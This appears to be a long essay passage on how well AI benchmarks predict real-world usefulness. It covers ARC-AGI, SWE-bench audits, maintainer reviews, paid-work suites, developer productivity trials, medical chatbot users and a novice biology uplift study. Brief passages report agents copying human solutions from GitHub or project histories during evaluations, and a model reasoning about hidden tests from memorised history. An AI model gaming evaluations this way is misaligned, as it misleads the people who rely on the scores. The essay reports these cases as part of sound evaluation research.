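### ARC-AGI and the choice of harness

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to isolate the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which is broader than execution. He argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure this ability because a system can become skilled at a task through practice or knowledge from training. Each grid puzzle therefore has its own rule and requires no specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 extends this approach to interactive environments, which the model has to figure out by acting in them.

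Models now solve nearly all the original puzzles. In 2026 ARC Prize verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but when it was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored only 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

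ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Whether it is the better measure of Astra depends on which ability the evaluator wants to isolate. If that ability is working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, 62.7% is too low, because the score rose to 99.9% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning, as a person trying the same environment would. If the ability includes keeping track of one's own conclusions, the 99.9% partly reflects help from OpenAI's software. The 99.9% is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra could do at work, provided customers get the same features.

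Even so, a near-perfect score would mostly rule out one explanation for failures at work. If Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI but struggled with a company's undocumented booking system, an inability to learn unfamiliar rules by trial and error would be a less likely cause. Astra might still lack knowledge of the business or misunderstand a customer who isn't sure what they want, and ARC-AGI is designed to exclude both problems.

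Dhar and colleagues go further, arguing that ARC-AGI scores are a poor guide to usefulness. They found that models with higher scores on the first two versions did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on tests of question answering, coding and extracting information from text. These comparisons predate Astra, and votes are a doubtful measure of useful work, but the results still make it hard to treat an ARC-AGI score as a general measure of capability.

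### Inconsistent models and purified water

Rein is pessimistic about fine-grained tests because he thinks neural networks are inconsistent, and results on Apple's puzzles give that view some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. That would be odd if both puzzles measured a single ability to plan. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the puzzles did not separate reasoning from familiarity, although Apple chose them partly to avoid that problem.

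However, some regularities do exist: self-conditioning appeared in many models, and Raju and Netrapalli needed only two numbers to predict the errors that models with hundreds of billions of parameters make on repetitive tasks. Rein may be right that nobody will find an equally simple account of software engineering.

Filan's analogy from *Inventing Temperature* suggests why isolating an ability could make an evaluation worse. Purified water superheated, while dust kept the temperature of ordinary steam steady. Filan compares this to economic growth, which is fairly smooth although it adds up the activities of many people. METR's time horizon may be smooth for a similar reason. Testing whether a model can write out every Tower of Hanoi move without tools is a bit like using purified water, because the score depends heavily on details such as how many moves the model must give at once.

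Isolation can still be useful under this analogy. Superheated water made a useless fixed point for a thermometer, but it helped to explain why ordinary steam is so regular. Filan also mentions cloud chambers, in which conditions too pure for a thermometer make a very sensitive detector. Physicists fill the chamber with vapour that has nothing to condense on, so when a particle passes through, the vapour condenses around its path and leaves a visible trail.

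Constructed languages can show whether a model follows the meaning of an instruction or copies common patterns. On ordinary text, both approaches often produce the same answer, so a familiar benchmark can't distinguish them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages whose rules conflict with those patterns, and gave the models no examples. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule.

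At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, which would be very hard to explain by copying. But one translation rule was much harder than another, and familiar-looking text still strongly influenced what the models wrote. These initial results come from fairly old models, and they are better evidence that models can follow new rules than that they can't.

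Controlled tests can also locate the point at which a model breaks down. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single accuracy figure hides this point because it averages over easy and hard cases. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) uses artificial environments for scientific discovery that raise one demand at a time. On group testing, a model it calls Flash succeeded every time at the lowest level of memory demand, 96% of the time at the second level, and 6% of the time at the third.

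Here too, the output limit makes it hard to tell whether Flash has a poor memory. Flash hit the limit on 27% of its decisions, so *Openhagen Worlds* can't fully separate reasoning errors from answers that were cut short. In a small pilot on the hardest tier, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 tasks and Flash solved 32. But Sol had a different harness and a higher reasoning setting, so some of that gap may be unrelated to the ability the tasks isolate.

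## Tasks taken from real work

An evaluator who copies real work doesn't have to guess which abilities the job requires. But someone still has to decide what counts as success, and a workplace rarely provides a scoring rule that a program can apply. SWE-bench relies on unit tests, but the maintainers who decide which changes go into a project's code usually want more than passing tests.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

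METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR had already used these issues in a trial of developers' speed, so it knew that each took a maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. It chose issues whose human solution included tests, and hid those tests from an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

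One issue is a request for a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one character. One of its 26 tests gives the function three emoji and checks that it can return the middle one. A program can check that result instantly, but it can't easily check whether the documentation would help the next programmer.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 submissions, each for a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of fault: missing core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other code quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission. Submissions that passed the tests would still need about 26 minutes of work, a third of the time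 a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

METR measured a 38% success rate, which the stricter standard brought down to zero. The issues were not unusually hard for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own suite, and the time-horizon formula gives it a 44% chance of success on a 1.3-hour task, close to the measured rate.

It is hard to tell from this study how much stricter the review was than the tests, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. Even if maintainers would accept half of all such patches, a reviewer would reject all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR's own staff. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need very high standards of documentation and testing, which a small company's internal tool may not need.

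In March 2026, METR ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

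Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted, half the human rate, gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR did not adjust the automatic score, because all the human patches pass the tests.

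METR reports an average gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' decisions of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Those two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Passes the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| As a share of the human rate | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers who reject about a third of good human patches would also reject about a third of equally good AI patches. That seems reasonable, but the one-third figure comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is large even at the low end of that range, but METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

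The gap also depends a lot on who is judging. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so that figure may reflect the project's standards or just one person's. An evaluator can't predict acceptance at a particular company by subtracting 24 points from a published score.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for breaking the project's conventions, which an employer might not mind. They rejected others because the patch broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, although it had passed the tests. METR also asked the maintainers to rate each patch's progress towards something they could merge. Even when METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were about half their test scores.

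The scoring rule changes time horizons even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its solutions were scored by tests and about 8 minutes when they were scored by maintainers. Both figures are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR found only weak evidence that the horizon was also growing more slowly under the maintainers' scoring.

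METR's study measured how good a model's first draft is, which is what many people take a SWE-bench score to mean. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without the automatic checks they normally run. METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and better prompts might fix many of the problems with style.

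### Newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these requirements scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on other criteria such as readability.

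Some of the checks cover things that ordinary unit tests miss. The model has to write its own tests, and the evaluator runs them on the old, broken code. Tests that pass there can't detect the problem. Another check limits which files the patch may change and by how much. A language model judges the readability of the code, and another adapts the hidden tests when a solution is correct but uses different names.

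In one task, the model has to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. Anyone running the program would see the right text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would go to a different place from the rest, so the solution doesn't meet the maintainer's requirements.

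Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. A strong 2026 model can apparently satisfy maintainers' written requirements most of the time on some real tasks and rarely on others, so realistic scoring does not lower results by a fixed amount.

These figures are weaker evidence than METR's in one respect, because no maintainer looked at the patches. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject and doesn't plan to publish the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels a later version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Another company's benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, scores models on correctness and "taste". Snorkel AI lists four 2026 models at the top with exactly 34.7% each, which is odd enough that the figure deserves little weight.

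Maintainers accept a much larger share of AI-written changes in everyday use. The 2026 study *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* counted 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, of which projects had merged 71.48%. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of the pull requests. Projects merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 82% of its bug fixes, but only 27% of Copilot's performance improvements.

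This is compatible with METR's result because the two groups of changes were selected differently. In everyday use, people decide which jobs to give an agent and can ask it to try again. Some may be merging changes into their own projects, where nobody else has to approve them. Projects also sometimes reject changes for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 AI-written fixes that projects had rejected. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had just been inactive for a long time, and in another 5.9% a different change had replaced it.

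A merge rate from the field is a poor measure of capability, even though its origin, setting and scoring rule are realistic. It depends on both the agent's ability and users' judgement about what to ask of it. If users learned to give an agent harder jobs, its merge rate could fall even as the agent improved.

### Tests that reject correct code

METR's studies concern patches that pass the tests but that maintainers won't accept. Tests can also fail a patch that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description for 82 of the problems (59.4%).

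In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, use type hints. The human fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, so a working solution that names the function something else fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three problems with a function in a single pull request. The task made from it describes only one of the problems, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the one described and still failed.

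OpenAI audited problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16.4% of the 500. A model that could solve only the fair problems would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

METR had assumed that the tests never reject good work. When it checked 27 issues, it found only one where they had. Its small, non-random sample is one reason for the difference. Another is that weak models fail mostly because their code is wrong, so faulty tests account for few of their failures. As models improve, faulty tests account for a growing share. A benchmark with a fixed number of bad tests can therefore measure one generation of models fairly well but be misleading for the next.

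OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

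The faults in SWE-bench Pro can lower or raise a model's score. Some tests are too strict, and some descriptions leave out requirements or mislead the model. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers saw this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks, and loose tests may not account for all of them.

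OpenAI blames the tasks' origin for much of this. People on a software project write issues for colleagues, often during a long discussion, and write tests to check the change they have just made. Nobody intended the issues and tests to work together as an exam. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, and hopes this will preserve the realism of real projects. FrontierCode takes this approach. Its tasks have a slightly less authentic origin than SWE-bench's, but its scoring rule is considerably more realistic.

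### Answers in the training data

Another problem with tasks from public projects is that their solutions are public too. AI developers train models on open-source code, so a model may have already seen the fix it is supposed to write, which evaluators call contamination.

OpenAI tested whether models had seen the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, over as many as 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the fix a human had written or exact details of the problem. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code and stated where it belonged. OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

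Suppose a model can solve 60% of a suite's problems without having seen the answers, and has also memorized the answers to a random 20%. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. The eight points gained from memorization will disappear when the model is used on a company's private code.

Memory helps a model most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. Engineers who could write a good fix would fail this problem unless they knew the project's history.

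An agent with internet access can look up a solution it hasn't memorized. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human solution on GitHub several times, and METR discarded those runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

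An older example shows how large the effect can be. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming puzzles from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy puzzles published before 5 September 2021 but none published later.

Contamination, where a model has already seen a task's answer, is a problem for the view that realism has value of its own. It clearly affects performance, and tasks copied from public projects have it while most of the target work doesn't. In this respect, a puzzle invented yesterday is closer to a new bug in a company's private code than a real 2019 bug from a public project is.

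### Two suites of paid work

Outside programming, two suites try to measure how much paid work AI systems can do, and their results differ widely. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, it reported that the best model's work was at least as good as a professional's on just under half of the tasks. *Remote Labor Index*, which appeared soon afterwards, reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects in its benchmark.

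Experts in each field write GDPval's tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. For each project, human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety judge whether the AI system's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

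Both headline figures therefore rely on people to compare a system's work with a professional's, so human grading alone can't explain the gap between the figures, although one group of graders may be stricter than the other.

Missing context is not a promising explanation either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both suites and a third, APEX-Agents. They describe the tasks in all three as well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on these suites to go along with real usefulness, but say even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because somebody would still have to work out what the client wants and turn it into a clear task.

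The length of the projects may matter, and many probably take more than a few hours, given the $600 price. But price barely helped predict o1's success on the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer, so relying on it here would be unwise.

A more plausible explanation is the kind of product the client wants. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture and product design, where a system has to produce something visual and notice when it looks wrong. Models are weaker at this than at text. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an informal test in which Epoch staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit. Models received the instruction manual and had to identify the step in which each part is first used. The best scored around 40%, while a person can probably do this in well under half an hour.

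If this explanation is right, the gap comes mostly from the mix of tasks, and neither suite is simply more realistic than the other. Evaluators could check this by grouping the tasks in both suites by the type of file the client expects and comparing the same model's results within each type. If the model did equally well on spreadsheets from both suites, their origin would matter little. If it still did much worse on the freelance projects, the cause would have to be something else about them, such as their length or the standard of the professionals' work.

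Results on the Remote Labor Index have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), compared with six when the index launched about eight months earlier. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center also gave these newer models a better harness, so not all of the improvement comes from the models.

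An automation rate, like the strict score on OSWorld 2.0, gives no credit for unfinished work. It is a sensible measure of whether a client could do without the freelancer, but it poorly reflects how much time the system could save.

### Work that is expensive to grade

Every suite described so far leaves out some fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. A benchmark has to give quick, repeatable scores for each new model, and as Epoch AI points out, this restricts it to "clean" tasks with a definite end.

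The shortage is probably worst among long tasks. A ten-minute job is often well defined, such as correcting one function, but a month's work is more likely to include deciding what to build, dropping an approach that isn't working and judging whether the result is good enough. Evaluators who need month-long tasks with automatic scoring have to choose from the unusual ones that have an exact specification, such as the MirrorCode task of rebuilding an existing program.

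This matters for time horizons because, as Greenblatt argues, models seem to do better on work that is easy to check. If clean tasks make up most of a suite at every length, and an even larger share of the long ones, the measured horizon will be too long. The size of the error is hard to estimate without testing models on some fuzzy tasks.

One way to grade fuzzy work is to use people who already judge it. Epoch AI cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. It suggests doing the same with best-paper awards at conferences, law reviews and short-story competitions. These judges already have standards they developed for people, and they don't need an answer key.

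Evaluators could also give an agent the research question behind an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the result. The agent could not have memorized the answer, and the authors would know the problem better than most outside reviewers. But they might find it hard to be fair to an approach that differs from their own.

Expert judges are expensive, especially if they have to study the problem first. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes to make grading cheaper by collecting tasks from engineers as they do their normal jobs. It would work like this:

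1. Before starting a piece of work, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a rough note of what they intend to do.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the finished version.
3. An AI system expands the note into a specification that an agent could follow, and writes conditions by which a language model could judge the result. A person, ideally the same engineer, checks both.
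4. An agent attempts the task, starting from the saved copy.
5. A language model grades the attempt using the conditions, or the engineer grades it directly.

The saving comes from the last step. An engineer who has just finished a job already knows where the difficulties were and what a good solution looks like, so they can judge whether they would have been willing to use the agent's work in place of their own. The proposal's guess is that this judgment would take less than 5% of the time that the task took to create. For a 40-hour task, that means under two hours per attempt, so an evaluator could grade 20 attempts in about the time it takes to do the work once. Clear failures would take less time to grade than borderline cases.

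The proposal also deals with some of the problems in SWE-bench. A company's private code is much less likely to be in the training data. If engineers saved every task they did for a month, not just those that seemed suitable, the suite would have about the same mix of tasks as their work that month. That would be close to Brunswik's representative design, although it would represent only those engineers.

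The third step is the weakest because the AI system writes the specification after the engineer has finished the work and made all the decisions. If the engineer spent two days discovering that customers needed a faster search rather than a better one, a specification that asks for a faster search removes the fuzzy part of the task. The conditions could also reward the engineer's particular solution, as the tests for pyreverse did. Evaluators could reduce both problems by giving the agent the original note and having the engineer grade the result, but the engineer would have to grade every new model and would remember less of the work each time.

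Even an engineer who remembers everything can judge a change only by what is visible at the time. Neither tests nor a maintainer's approval can establish whether it will make the next change harder or bring the system down six months later, which is part of what an employer pays for.

Some work still could not be tested directly, such as writing a strategy document or exploring a research question that may lead nowhere. The proposal is to include such work in a larger task with a clearer result. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to set priorities and decide how to spend its budget, and it will probably miss the goal if it does this badly. Evaluators would learn whether the agent had enough judgement to succeed, though a failure might equally be due to a bug in its code.

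## When people or physical work stand between the model and the result

An engineer who is happy to use an agent's work still has to describe the task, wait for the result and check it. A test that grades only the result leaves these costs out. Yet people often take one high score to support three different claims:

- The model can do the task alone.
- A person does the task better or faster with the model than without it.
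- An organisation that uses the model gets more finished work.

How well a model does a task, how much time it saves its user, and how much more a team gets done each need separate evidence. A model might write correct code half the time and still slow its user down, because finding out which half is correct takes longer than writing the code would. A programmer who works twice as fast may just give a busy reviewer twice as many changes to read. Conversely, a model that can't fix a bug alone may still save a programmer an hour by finding the right file.

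### Developers on their own projects

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI makes experienced developers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

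The developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can increase both without raising productivity, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

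Some simple arithmetic shows how a model that passes the tests 38% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did alone on some of the trial's issues, can fail to save time. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand. The developer spends *c* minutes describing it to the model and checking the draft. With probability *q* the draft is usable and needs *r* more minutes of work, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The model saves time on average only if

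$$c < q\,(T - r)$$

With METR's figures for those issues (*T* = 78, *r* = 26 and *q* = 38%), the right-hand side is about 20 minutes. A developer who spent 25 minutes on instructions and checking would lose time. The developers in the trial could use AI for any part of a task, so this calculation only illustrates how instructing and checking a model can take more time than it saves.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI did not use. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on issues they knew well. A user's familiarity with a project doesn't affect a model working alone, so it would not appear in a list of features that predict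 that model's success.

An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, used an artificial task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues give the speedup as 56%. The speedup may have come from the kind of program rather than the artificial setting, because the server was small and new, and models' training data probably contained many like it. Becker and colleagues say their own results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A programmer who really needed a small server might have saved just as much time as the people in the trial.

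### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part as a result. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task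 had taken.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, six take 55 minutes each and four take 20 minutes each, so AI saves 32% of the time overall. If the developer keeps the four quick ones out of the trial, the measured saving is only 8%.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups. The first trial had some of the same bias. A participant says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not submit large open-ended tasks, or tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

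The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about a narrow set of conditions in early 2025, but a poor estimate of how AI affects developers' speed now. The finding about self-assessment will probably stay true for longer. Developers who had just finished the work misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 39 percentage points, so users' reports that a model helps them are weak evidence that it does.

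### The public and medical chatbots

In METR's first trial, the model worked alone on only a few of the developers' tasks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison because it gave the same medical cases to models alone and to people using models. The study tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

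Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. They agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

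When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action and better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

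Information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points had been lost before the person got an answer. At least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the person's final choice.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so people were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

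Some of the mistakes were clearly the models' own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

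Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. In this test, one language model played the patient and asked another for help. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing an action, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, but they give no reason to use simulated patients in place of real ones.

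A conversation with a simulated patient looks much more like the target work than an exam question does, so this result supports the view that appearance has little value of its own. The simulated patients didn't leave out symptoms and disregard good suggestions the way real people do. But the result also poses a problem for the argument that evaluators can list the features that matter and build them into artificial tasks. An evaluator could easily have listed "the patient may leave things out" without knowing which things patients leave out.

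The study is itself unrealistic in some ways. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them and had no reason to be frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Medical expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem, though. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

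### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory biology also requires physical work. By mid-2025, the leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of developing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Some researchers worried that models could help beginners acquire dangerous skills, and developers use tests like these to assess that risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helped beginners do laboratory work.

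Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

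The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that this comparison can't show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models somewhat reducing a novice's chance of success and with models more than doubling it.

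Other results suggest a modest benefit. When the task was to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, which captures progress that a count of finished tasks would miss. For 21 of the steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger among those with models.

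Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye are probably easier to learn from a video than from text. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one. But poor use of the models can't be the whole explanation, since people who used them more did no better at growing cells. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

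The high benchmark scores are consistent with the 5.2% completion rate because expert-written questions test whether a model can answer an expert. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. The trial also differed from the threat, since the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not let people study the techniques between sessions.

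Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and for most of the trial they used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to those participants using those models, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from 2026 models or more skilled users.

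### More code and slightly more software

Even when a tool makes each person faster, the extra work has to pass through other people before anyone can use it. Earlier sections described maintainers rejecting AI-written changes that passed the tests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from lines of code to published releases.

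They compared developers who had started using an AI coding tool with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table adds up the estimated effects of all three, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
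| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as review. If incoming work is multiplied by *A* and the effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

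$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

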